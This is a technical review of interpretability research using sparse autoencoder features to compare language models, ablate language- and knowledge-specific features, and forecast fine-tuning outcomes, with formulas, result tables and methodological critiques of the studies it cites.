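Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, avoid the need for matched dictionaries by looking for features of the text on which two models perform differently. For each word, they take a 768-number description of the word in context from a separate language model, and add the probabilities that the two models being compared gave to that word:

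$$x_w = [\,e_w,\; p_{w,1},\; p_{w,2}\,].$$

They train one SAE with 3,000 features on these vectors, giving extra weight to the probabilities so that they influence the features it learns. They keep the features whose most strongly activating words show a large difference between the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labels each group of words, and they discard groups that don't make sense.

They applied the method to about 80 million words to compare versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2. The number of features distinguishing two models didn't correspond to their overall difference in *perplexity*, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). Llama-7B had a perplexity of 9.9 and its chat version 13.9, but the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 features that distinguished them. Llama and OLMo models of the same size differed by less than 0.1 in perplexity, yet those comparisons produced the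 most distinguishing features.

BehaviorBox is useful for finding where two models differ. In one comparison, larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and vernacular. It can find features even when two models have the same perplexity, if one is much better at one kind of text and much worse at another. But a small advantage on many unrelated words can lower a model's perplexity without producing a clear feature. BehaviorBox's features also describe text and performance, so their number doesn't show how many features either model has inside it.

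A crosscoder can compare the models' internal features instead. Because each model has its own encoder and decoder, their activation vectors can even have different lengths. Researchers have already used crosscoders to compare pretrained models with their chat versions. Bayazit and colleagues describe a standard score for how far a feature belongs to the second of two models:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert W^{(2)}_{dec,i}\rVert}{\lVert W^{(1)}_{dec,i}\rVert + \lVert W^{(2)}_{dec,i}\rVert}.$$

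A score near 0 means the feature belongs mainly to the first model, a score near 1 means it belongs mainly to the second, and a score near 0.5 means both models have it.

No study appears to have used matched dictionaries to count one domain's features in many models and then compared the counts with the models' test scores. The Pythia models would suit such a study because they come in many sizes and have public checkpoints. A researcher could train one crosscoder on several of them, pick out the chemistry features with one rule, and count how many each model has. Using one crosscoder would keep the dictionary's width, seed and training text the same for every model.

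The researcher would still have to decide how long a decoder direction must be for a feature to count as present. Ge and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.3 when they measured feature lifetimes, because their crosscoder leaves small values even where a feature is inactive. The crosscoder would also have to be wide enough to include rare chemical concepts, which may be the ones only the better models have learned.

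## What happens to performance when a domain's features are removed

If a model's ability in a domain depends on the features counted for it, removing those features should reduce the ability, and removing more should reduce it further. Several groups have tested this with languages and with bodies of factual knowledge.

### Ablation and its baseline

*Ablation* means switching off part of a model and measuring how its output changes. For a dictionary feature, this usually means setting its activity to zero. If $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of a layer's activations $x$, the reconstruction without feature $j$ is

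$$\hat{x}_{-j} = \hat{x} - f_j(x)\,W^{dec}_j.$$

Hoang and colleagues run the rest of the model once from $\hat{x}_{-j}$ and once from $\hat{x}$, and take the difference in output as the feature's effect. They don't use the original activations $x$ as the baseline, because replacing $x$ with the imperfect reconstruction $\hat{x}$ already changes the output.

Suppose a model scores 80% on a chemistry exam, 65% when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces one layer's activations, and 62% when a researcher also removes the chemistry features from that reconstruction. Removing the features lowers the score by 3 points. A researcher who compared the final score with the original model's would attribute an 18-point drop to the features, but 15 of those points come from the dictionary's errors.

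A researcher can also subtract the feature from the original activations, which gives $x - f_j(x)\,W^{dec}_j$. This keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the unmodified model is the right baseline. With either method, the ablated run and the baseline run should differ only in the feature.

### Removing a language's features

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used a stronger kind of ablation. For a feature with direction $\hat{d}$ (scaled to length 1), they replaced the activations $x$ with

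$$x' = x - \hat{d}\,\hat{d}^{\top}x.$$

One study ranked features by how much more active they were in one language than in nine others, then removed the top two, one layer at a time, in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Its method removes everything along a feature's direction, including anything that other, overlapping features contribute. Loss rose much more on text in that language than on text in the others, but the size of the effect varied widely between layers.

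Deng and colleagues also compared removing French features singly and together in Gemma-2-2B. In some layers, removing both raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. On Spanish and Japanese text, the combined effect was roughly the sum of the separate ones. Possibly, either feature is enough for later layers to process the text as French, so the loss rises little until both are removed.

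Andrylie and colleagues suppressed all of a language's features at once, in every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. They subtracted a fixed share of each feature's maximum activity at every token, whether or not the feature was active there, rather than setting the features to zero. This usually raised perplexity in that language. The table shows results from the weaker end of the range of strengths they tried. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so the last column puts languages with different starting perplexities on one scale.

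| Language | Features suppressed | Perplexity before | Rise in perplexity | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5 | 25.2 | 18.5 | 0.55 |
| French | 11 | 18.4 | 2.5 | 0.13 |
| German | 13 | 24.0 | 2.1 | 0.08 |
| Italian | 18 | 20.6 | 65.2 | 1.43 |
| Korean | 22 | 40.3 | 103.1 | 1.27 |
| Chinese | 24 | 49.4 | 3.2 | 0.06 |
| Russian | 26 | 20.8 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Japanese | 33 | 32.7 | 8.7 | 0.24 |
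| Vietnamese | 37 | 44.9 | 9.0 | 0.18 |
| Bulgarian | 50 | 21.4 | 20.0 | 0.66 |
| Portuguese | 54 | 28.3 | 484 | 2.90 |
| Thai | 64 | 16.1 | 100.8 | 1.98 |

The number of features explains part of the pattern. Across these 12 languages, its rank correlation with the rise in loss is 0.41. Including the other three languages, English, Hindi and Turkish, would strengthen the trend. English has few features and the smallest rise in perplexity, 0.8. Hindi and Turkish have more than 160 features combined, and their perplexity rose by about 21 and 1,000, respectively.

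Removing a similar number of features had very different effects across languages. Suppressing 22 Korean features raised the loss by 1.27, while suppressing 24 Chinese features raised it by 0.06. Suppressing the five Spanish features did more than ten times as much damage as suppressing the 26 Russian ones.

The method may also produce some of the correlation. Each feature removed means another subtraction, so activations tend to change more in total for languages with more features. A fairer test would be to suppress the same number of features in each language, or to keep the total size of the change constant.

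Andrylie and colleagues also suppressed the features common to all 15 languages, and English perplexity rose only from 40.1 to 41.0 at a strength of 0.2. Neither set of features seems to account for much of the model's performance in English, which may depend on many narrower features that the counting rule leaves out.

Perplexity and task accuracy can also respond differently to the same removal. Suppressing the English features had little effect on English perplexity, but it cut English accuracy on XWinograd, the pronoun test, from 81% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy in the five other languages tested fell to between 49% and 54%. Suppressing the French features left French accuracy unchanged at 65%. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed features only in layers 3 to 13, most scores changed little. They conclude that language-specific features don't reliably affect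 task performance, and that tasks probably depend on other features.

In Hoang and colleagues' test with invented rules, removing the largest set of features had the least effect. They also removed single features across many prompts, and few of these features affected the output consistently. Features for facts, such as a city's country, had somewhat more consistent effects than features for following patterns in the prompt. An effect measured on one set of prompts may therefore not hold for another.

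### Removing a body of knowledge

Researchers also remove features to make a model lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest, which is called *unlearning*. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this with hazardous biology knowledge in two small Gemma models. They started from a benchmark of 1,273 multiple-choice questions and kept only those that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options, since those answers were unlikely to be guesses. This left 172 questions for the older model.

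Setting a feature to zero did not stop the model from answering correctly. One feature in the older model fired on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. On a question that activated it, the model gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99, and zeroing the feature made no noticeable difference. The model switched confidently to a wrong answer only when Farrell and colleagues forced the feature to about −18, far outside its normal range of 0 to 11. A change that large pushes the activations to values they would never normally take, so the wrong answer doesn't show that the model had been relying on the feature.

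The test on the newer model used a dictionary of about 16,000 features and selected those that fired often on specialist biology text but rarely on Wikipedia. Forcing 10 to 20 of these to negative values whenever they were active made the model fail a significant proportion of the questions. Using more features did not help. Ten gave the best trade-off, adding less loss on ordinary web text than 20 or 50.

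Farrell and colleagues compared the SAE method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which retrains some of the model's weights to disrupt its activations on the target subject. The two methods removed similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE method did more damage to performance on unrelated subjects such as geography and US history, although it seemed to increase loss on web text less. They concluded that SAE-based unlearning would have to improve to match existing methods.

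In a control experiment, the activations were pushed in a random feature's direction each time a biology feature fired. This was much less effective than using the biology feature's own direction in the newer model, but about as effective in the older one. Some of the apparent unlearning in the older model may therefore be general disruption that occurs when the subject is biology.

A more recent study varied the size of the dictionary. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, taught four small models facts about invented authors and then tried to make them forget one author at a time. They suppressed the 50 to 500 features that were most specific to that author. Their measure of success was selectivity, the rise in loss on the target author divided by the rise on the others:

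$$S = \frac{\Delta_{\text{forget}}}{\Delta_{\text{retain}}}.$$

In GPT-2 Large, selectivity rose from 1.08 with a dictionary of 4,000 features to 5.52 with one of 64,000. It also rose in Llama 3.2 1B, from 3.08 to 6.06, but fell slightly in GPT-2 Small, from 2.34 to 2.03. Hatua and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries help when they separate the target author's features from other authors' features. In GPT-2 Large, the overlap between the two sets of active features fell from 90% to 80%.

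Their baseline allows another explanation. They ran the edited model on the SAE's reconstruction but measured the rise in loss from the original model, so both rises include the reconstruction error. Suppose that suppressing the features adds 1.0 to the loss on the target author and 0.1 to the loss on the others, and that the reconstruction alone adds $r$ to both. Then

$$S = \frac{1.0 + r}{0.1 + r}.$$

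If $r$ is 2, selectivity is 1.4. If a wider dictionary reduces $r$ to 0.2, selectivity rises to 4, even though the suppressed features are no more specific than before. This effect can't easily explain the fall in GPT-2 Small, but it could account for part of the gain in the larger models. An extra run on the reconstruction with no features suppressed would distinguish between the two explanations.

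### When other parts of the model compensate

If removing a feature has a small effect, that doesn't prove the feature is unimportant, because other parts of the model may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers knocked out one attention layer, another had a larger effect than before. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for single attention heads in many later layers of different models, though it was noisy and incomplete.

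In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the judgement. When the researchers set those neurons to the values they would have had on the opposite statement, the model's preference for the right answer fell by 53–57%.

Other components pushed against the right answer even in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues call these *counterweights*. As the researchers weakened the main neurons' signal, the counterweights' opposition weakened in proportion. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal (1 when intact, 0 when removed), the contribution of component $r$ is

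$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

and a counterweight has a negative $\gamma_r$. For example, suppose the main neurons contribute 3 units to the right answer, and a counterweight has an own value of 0.5 and a $\gamma$ of −1. The intact model has $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$ units. After the researcher removes the main signal, the counterweight adds 0.5 instead of subtracting it, so the total falls by 2 units and the main neurons look a third less important than they are.

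Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 responded in this way, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers chose the components for their connection with words about truth, so the sample was not random. The components were also not dictionary features, but removing a dictionary feature changes the input to the same later layers, so counterweights could hide its effect too.

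Feature splitting causes a related problem. Suppose a narrow dictionary has one feature for acids and a wide dictionary has ten, each active on a tenth of the relevant tokens. Removing the one feature may do as much damage as removing all ten. As more of the ten are removed, the damage would rise steadily, as one would expect if each feature added to the model's ability, even though the model uses the information in the same way whichever dictionary is applied.

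### What ablation leaves behind

Removing every feature labeled as chemistry would still leave some of the model's information about chemistry in place, partly because of absorption. In the spelling example, removing the general "starts with S" feature would not have stopped the model from naming the first letter of "short".

The reconstruction error is another. The original activations are

$$x = \hat{x} + e,$$

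where $e$ is the part the SAE misses. If a researcher subtracts features from $x$, later layers can still use $e$. If the researcher runs both the baseline and the ablation on the reconstruction, $e$ is missing from both, and the comparison can't detect any ability that depended on it.

This remainder can be large. In Koriagin and colleagues' general dictionary, it was 43% of the variance on chemistry text. Because variance doesn't measure knowledge, that 43% could contain much of what the model knows about chemistry or very little. Training simple classifiers to recognise chemical concepts from $e$ alone would give some idea of how much it contains.

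### Number or causal weight

If the effects of separate features simply added up, the total effect of a domain's features would be

$$W = N\bar{w},$$

where $N$ is their number and $\bar{w}$ is their average causal weight, the change in performance that removing one of them produces. The count would then be a good guide to the total only if $\bar{w}$ were similar across domains. Among the 12 languages in the table, $N$ varies 13-fold, from 5 to 64, while the rise in loss per feature varies about 60-fold. The true-or-false experiment is more extreme, with one or two neurons out of hundreds of thousands accounting for most of the judgement.

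The effect of removing a domain's features is therefore a better guide to what a model relies on than the number of features. Measuring this effect takes more work, because researchers have to remove features both singly and in groups, test the removals on varied prompts, and compare the drop in performance with the drop from removing randomly chosen features that are equally active.

The drop in score after a domain's features are removed does not measure the model's capability in that domain. If the ablation removes the ability completely, the score falls to chance, which is 25% on a four-option exam. A model that started at 90% would lose 65 points and one that started at 40% would lose 15, but these losses are just the original scores minus chance. If the ablation is incomplete, the loss depends on how much of the ability is concentrated in the removed features. A strong model that relies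 on thousands of features for chemistry could then lose less than a weak model that relies on ten.

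## Feature measures that do forecast performance

Researchers have had more success using features to forecast the effects of *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset to improve it at a particular task. One measure compares the features the dataset activates with those the task involves. Another identifies the features that training is likely to change and measures how much the model uses them for other subjects.

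### Coverage of a task's features

A dataset for teaching a model to detect toxic requests should include the many forms they take. If no example involves drug dealing, features for drug dealing will not activate during training, and the model may not learn to treat them as signs of toxicity. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a measure called Feature Activation Coverage (FAC).

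They trained one SAE with 65,536 features on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4o-mini summarised the ten passages that activated each feature most and judged whether the feature was relevant to the task. A feature for questions about robbery was relevant to toxicity, for example, while one for the word "According" was not. Next, they ran a reference corpus of conversations through the model and listed the relevant features that activated on at least one text, $F_{\text{ref}}$. They made the same list for the training dataset, $F_{\text{data}}$. Coverage is the ratio of the two:

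$$\mathrm{FAC} = \frac{|F_{\text{data}}|}{|F_{\text{ref}}|}.$$

A feature counts as active on a text if its activity exceeds a threshold $\delta$, zero by default, on at least one token. As written, the formula also credits a dataset for relevant features that the reference corpus lacks. Counting only features that appear in both lists would keep the ratio between 0 and 1.

Li and colleagues justify the measure with a bound on the gap between a fine-tuned model's loss on the target task and its loss on the training data:

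$$\text{gap} \le 2C\,\Delta + \text{sampling error}.$$

Here $C$ is the largest possible loss on one example, and $\Delta$ is the distance between the distributions of the training text and the task's text. If a feature is common in the task but never activates on the training data, the two distributions must differ, so adding examples that activate it should reduce $\Delta$. But lowering an upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. Also, a single example satisfies the coverage rule, even if the feature is far more common in the task.

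Coverage tracked performance closely. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on datasets made by different methods and tested how well it detected toxic queries among 2,853 real user queries, about 7% of which were toxic. Their score was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a classifier catches most toxic queries with few false alarms. Coverage and AUPRC had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. The Pearson correlations for their other tasks ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. Simpler measures of variety were much worse at predicting toxicity detection. The share of distinct words, for example, had a correlation of −0.58 with AUPRC.

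Li and colleagues don't state how many datasets the 0.95 correlation is based on. It is probably about ten, because their comparison for this task has eight synthetic datasets and two baselines made from human data. With ten independent points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the relationship is probably strong, but its exact strength is uncertain.

The coverage figures for the synthetic datasets also seem to use a smaller denominator than the formula, counting only the relevant features missing from the starting dataset. One starting dataset lacked 214 of the relevant features in the reference corpus, and the reported coverage of 81.78% after adding new examples matches 175 out of 214. The tests of steering a model's behaviour had far fewer missing features, five for sycophancy and seven for survival instinct. If the correlations use the same scale, coverage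 for sycophancy could take only six values.

### Adding the missing features

Coverage could correlate with performance across datasets because better methods of producing data improve coverage and other qualities together. Li and colleagues tested the effect of coverage more directly by varying it while using the same method throughout. For each missing feature, they gave a language model the feature's description and asked for candidate texts. They then showed it one candidate that activated the feature strongly and one that activated it weakly, asked for more, and kept the texts that activated the feature most strongly.

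They did this for 30%, 60%, 90% and 100% of the missing features. In one version, they added one example per feature, so higher coverage also meant more data. In the other, they always used 200 examples. Toxicity detection improved with each increase in coverage in both versions. At a given level of coverage, raising the number of examples to 200 helped only slightly.

The table shows scores at three of the levels for three tasks. Reward modelling means predicting which of two answers people prefer. The win rate for instruction following is against answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Li and colleagues don't give the dataset size for each score, so extra data may account for some of the increases.

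| Missing features targeted | Toxicity detection (AUPRC) | Reward modelling (accuracy) | Instruction following (win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45.6% | 68.6% | 10.2% |
| 60% | 46.6% | 71.6% | 18.1% |
| 100% | 49.1% | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The baseline AUPRC was 39.0%, so targeting the first 30% of features produced about two thirds of the total gain in toxicity detection. Some of that gain may come simply from having well-made examples of toxic requests. The 3.5-point rise from 30% to 100% is better evidence that coverage itself helps.

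Another test compared ways of choosing what to generate, using the same number of examples for each. Targeting missing features gave an AUPRC of 62.6%, compared with 50.6% for randomly chosen SAE features. These higher scores come from a setup that also trained some weights inside the model, while the scores in the table come from training only a classifier on top of it. But the baseline given for this comparison is 38.97%, the same as in the classifier-only setup, so some of the figures may come from different setups.

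### The activation threshold

Raising the threshold for counting a feature as active lowers coverage. For the toxicity data, coverage was 82% at a threshold of 0, 46% at 1 and 41% at 2. A coverage figure, like a raw count, therefore means little without its threshold.

Comparisons can still work if every dataset uses the same threshold. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 hardly changed the number of missing features, because it removed features from both the reference list and the starting dataset's list, but AUPRC still rose. Li and colleagues suggest that a higher threshold filters out examples that express a feature only faintly. So the quality of the examples affected performance, not only the number of missing features. At a threshold of 4, too few features remained to target, and performance fell.

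How often or how strongly each feature fired mattered less. Li and colleagues got an AUPRC of 62.6% with the simple yes-or-no rule, 61.7% when they weighted features by how many examples activated them, and 63.0% when they weighted them by average strength.

### Mathematics and code

The gains were much smaller on tasks that require many steps of reasoning. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary.

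| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | LiveCodeBench before | LiveCodeBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.8% | 84.5% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7% | 62.2% | 6.9% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.3% | 85.6% | 10.7% | 11.5% |

The scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, are consistent with a set of 131 problems, in which case the gains would be zero, two and one more problems solved. The gains on GSM8K's arithmetic problems are also small enough to be due to chance. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on computations spread over many layers, which features from a single layer don't capture. Alternatively, Llama and Qwen may already have done well enough on GSM8K that a small dataset had little to add.

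### Predicting side effects of fine-tuning

Training a model on one subject can change its performance in others. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to predict, before any fine-tuning, where these changes will be largest. Their measure, the SAE-based Transferability Score (STS), relies on the fact that worked examples in a prompt can have effects similar to training on them.

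Let $h_j(x)$ be the activity of feature $j$ on a question $x$ from the planned training data, and let $h_j(c, x)$ be its activity when worked examples $c$ come before the question. For each feature, the method calculates the average squared change and keeps the $N$ features that change most:

$$D_N = \operatorname{TopN}_j\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\left(h_j(c,x)-h_j(x)\right)^2\right].$$

It then measures how strongly another subject uses those features. In the simpler version, the score is their total activity on questions $\tilde{x}$ from that subject:

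$$\mathrm{STS}_{\text{act}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}} \sum_{j\in D_N} h_j(\tilde{x}).$$

The alternative version adds worked examples from the other subject and measures how much the same features change. Both versions use $N = 100$, so a subject scores higher only if the same 100 features activate or change more strongly, not if it has more features.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The method had picked 57 of the 100 most-changed features before fine-tuning. Two random sets of 100 from this dictionary's 28,672 features would share fewer than one on average.

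Accuracy on a mathematics test dropped quickly as more features were set to zero, starting with those that fine-tuning had changed most. It stayed high when random features were zeroed instead. This supports a link between the features changed by fine-tuning and mathematical skill, but the random features were a weak control because most of them would hardly fire on mathematics problems.

### How well the score predicts changes

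Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on LIMO and measured the change in accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 14 subjects. The table shows the correlation between each version of the score and the size of the change.

| Model | Activity version | Worked-example version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.77 |

All but one of the correlations are above 0.7. For Qwen, the worked-example version also gave correlations of 0.77 when the training data were programming problems and 0.71 when they were conversations about health.

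Predictive accuracy depended mostly on choosing the right features. In one test with Qwen, STS had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual changes, compared with 0.08 for a predictor trained on the activity of SAE features and 0.03 for one that used the model's raw activations. Comparing the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, which requires doing the training first, still gave a correlation of only 0.61.

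These correlations cover only some of the 14 subjects. Zhang and colleagues describe choosing four with the largest and smallest changes, which could mean four in total or four of each. Two unrelated quantities would have a correlation of at least 0.79 in either direction about one time in five with four subjects, and about one time in fifty with eight.

Picking extreme cases also inflates a correlation. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.5 across all 14 subjects would become about 0.6 among the eight most extreme and 0.7 among the four most extreme. The reported uncertainties of 0.01 to 0.03 come from repeating each experiment three times, so they don't reflect the small number of subjects.

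The score also depends on the dictionary. On Gemma, the correlation was 0.78 with an L0 of 13 and 0.65 with an L0 of 109, although it did not fall steadily in between. It was also lower with a 16,000-feature dictionary than with a 131,000-feature one. Zhang and colleagues argue that features in sparser dictionaries have clearer meanings, which makes the relevant ones easier to find. This is hard to reconcile with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence that features become more mixed when L0 is too low. With so few subjects, some of the difference between 0.78 and 0.65 could be noise.

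STS predicts the size of a change but not its direction. This mattered little for most MMLU-Pro subjects, because training on LIMO lowered nearly all the scores. Qwen's accuracy fell by 9.8 points in engineering and 0.2 points in law. It mattered in mathematics, where the same training raised accuracy on one test from 74.7% to 81.3% but lowered it by 2.9 points on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions.

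The forecast also worked poorly for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of training it on given solutions. The features that changed in response to worked examples overlapped much less with those that reinforcement learning changed. When Zhang and colleagues used the features that reinforcement learning had changed, the correlation became strong again, but they could identify those features only after training the model.

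Forecasts from STS can still help in planning a dataset. Zhang and colleagues added 220 engineering and law examples to LIMO. Extra examples improved accuracy much more in engineering than in law. Dividing the examples in proportion to the two subjects' scores gave balanced performance, and the model still reached 80.1% on the mathematics test.

### Choosing examples by their features

Features can also help choose examples from an existing dataset. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) introduced a method that builds a subset by adding examples with features the subset doesn't yet contain. *Follow the Features* instead favours features that are active on average across the dataset and fire with consistent strength, then picks the 100 examples that express the top five most strongly.

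Replacing one of the five features with a randomly chosen one, to add variety, raised a combined score for instruction following and standard benchmarks from 3.68 to 4.18. The score for 100 random examples was 2.77. Most of the gain came from the instruction-following win rate, which rose from 1.96% to 2.24%. That is less than one extra win per run on the 300 questions used, so this is weak evidence that feature diversity helps.

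The selection method in *Follow the Features* did better than two existing methods when used to train Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, but worse than both when used to train Qwen 3 8B on another. The paper's main tests used a single dictionary width, layer and L0, so the effect of those choices is unknown.

Coverage can predict performance without a dictionary at all. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, grouped training examples into clusters according to the model's internal vectors. If $P$ gives the share of the full dataset in each cluster and $Q$ gives the share of a selected subset, the difference between them is

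$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q),$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is zero when the subset has the same mix as the full dataset. Across three question-answering datasets and two models, its rank correlation with accuracy after fine-tuning was between −0.71 and −0.90, so subsets that better represented the full data gave better results.

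Subset size may explain part of this. The subsets ranged from 1% to 75% of the data, and smaller subsets tend to be less representative and provide less training. Pandia and colleagues leave open whether the relationship is causal. Still, when they chose one example from each cluster of a varied instruction dataset, training on that 5% of the data gave 62.6% on MMLU, slightly above the 62.2% from training on all of it.

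These results suggest that much of FAC's success comes from comparing a dataset with a reference set, which doesn't require SAE features. The SAE may still improve the forecasts. In Li and colleagues' toxicity test, covering missing SAE features gave an AUPRC of 62.6%, compared with 45.6% for covering clusters of the model's internal vectors, though the setups are uncertain in the same way as in the comparison with random features. Other forecasting methods use activations directly. *TuneAhead* (2026), for example, includes the share of near-zero activations among its inputs for predicting fine-tuning results.

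### Why coverage works better than a raw count

FAC uses the same dictionary for the dataset and the reference corpus, so a change in width or sparsity affects both parts of the ratio. Suppose a dataset activates $a$ of the $b$ relevant features in a reference corpus. A wider dictionary then splits every feature into $m$ narrower ones, and the dataset activates all the pieces of the features it activated before. Its count rises from $a$ to $ma$, but its coverage is

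$$\frac{ma}{mb} = \frac{a}{b}.$$

The cancellation is only partial, because a small dataset may activate some pieces of a feature and miss others. Li and colleagues found that width made little difference to the usefulness of the data they generated. AUPRC was 59.7% with 16,384 features, 62.6% with 65,536 and 62.7% with 131,072.

Counting only relevant features keeps unrelated variety in a dataset from raising the ratio. The relevance judgments don't have to be perfect. Human reviewers confirmed 84–86% of the features that GPT-4o-mini selected, and reversing a random 20% of its judgments lowered AUPRC only from 62.6% to 59.7%.

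A count and a coverage score can disagree. For example, suppose a reference corpus activates 200 features relevant to toxicity, each linked to one kind of toxic request, and all 200 kinds are equally common in the test. Dataset A contains conversations on many subjects but only a few kinds of toxic request. Dataset B covers fewer subjects but many more kinds of toxic request.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
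|---|---|---|
| All features activated | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Relevant features activated, out of 200 | 60 | 150 |
| Coverage | 30% | 75% |

Suppose also that a fine-tuned model catches 90% of the kinds of toxic request it has seen and 40% of the others. After training on A, it would catch

$$0.30 \times 0.9 + 0.70 \times 0.4 = 55\%$$

of toxic requests. After training on B, it would catch

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 77.5\%.$$

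Coverage correctly ranks B above A, while the total count puts A first. Counting only relevant features also gives the right order here, but it can give the wrong one if the datasets have different dictionaries. If an analyst used a wider dictionary for A that split each relevant feature into four, A could have 240 relevant features to B's 150. A's coverage would still be 30%, because the reference corpus would have 800 relevant features in that dictionary.

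Coverage can also mislead if the reference corpus is a poor match for the task. If the corpus contained only requests about theft, a dataset about theft could have 100% coverage and still leave the model unable to recognise threats. Adding examples never reduces coverage, so a large, repetitive dataset can score as well as a small, efficient one.

### Why these measures don't rank models

FAC measures a dataset, so it can't show how capable a model already is. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the same synthetic toxicity data, which they designed using Llama's features. Coverage was therefore the same for all three, but their scores differed.

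| Model | Baseline AUPRC | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0% | 49.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.7% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 51.4% | 68.2% |

The data helped every model, but coverage could not have predicted that Qwen would finish about 20 points ahead of the others.

Counting each model's toxicity features would not have predicted it either. According to Li and colleagues, Mistral activated the most such features and Qwen the fewest clearly toxic ones, roughly the reverse of their ranking by baseline score. They attribute this to differences in safety training. Three models are too few to establish a negative relationship. Their chart's caption also describes the features as missing rather than active, so it is not entirely clear what the numbers represent.

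Features from one model can help another model more than its own features do. Qwen scored 1.6 to 5.1 points higher when the synthetic data targeted Llama's features rather than its own, although Llama had the lower baseline. Useful features for designing training data therefore don't have to come from the model that is best at the task.

STS has a similar limit, because it predicts how much fine-tuning will change a model's accuracy but not what the accuracy was beforehand. A model that scores 30% in engineering and one that scores 70% could have the same STS and lose the same number of points. The Competency Gaps method does assign each feature a current skill level, but it derives that level from benchmark scores.
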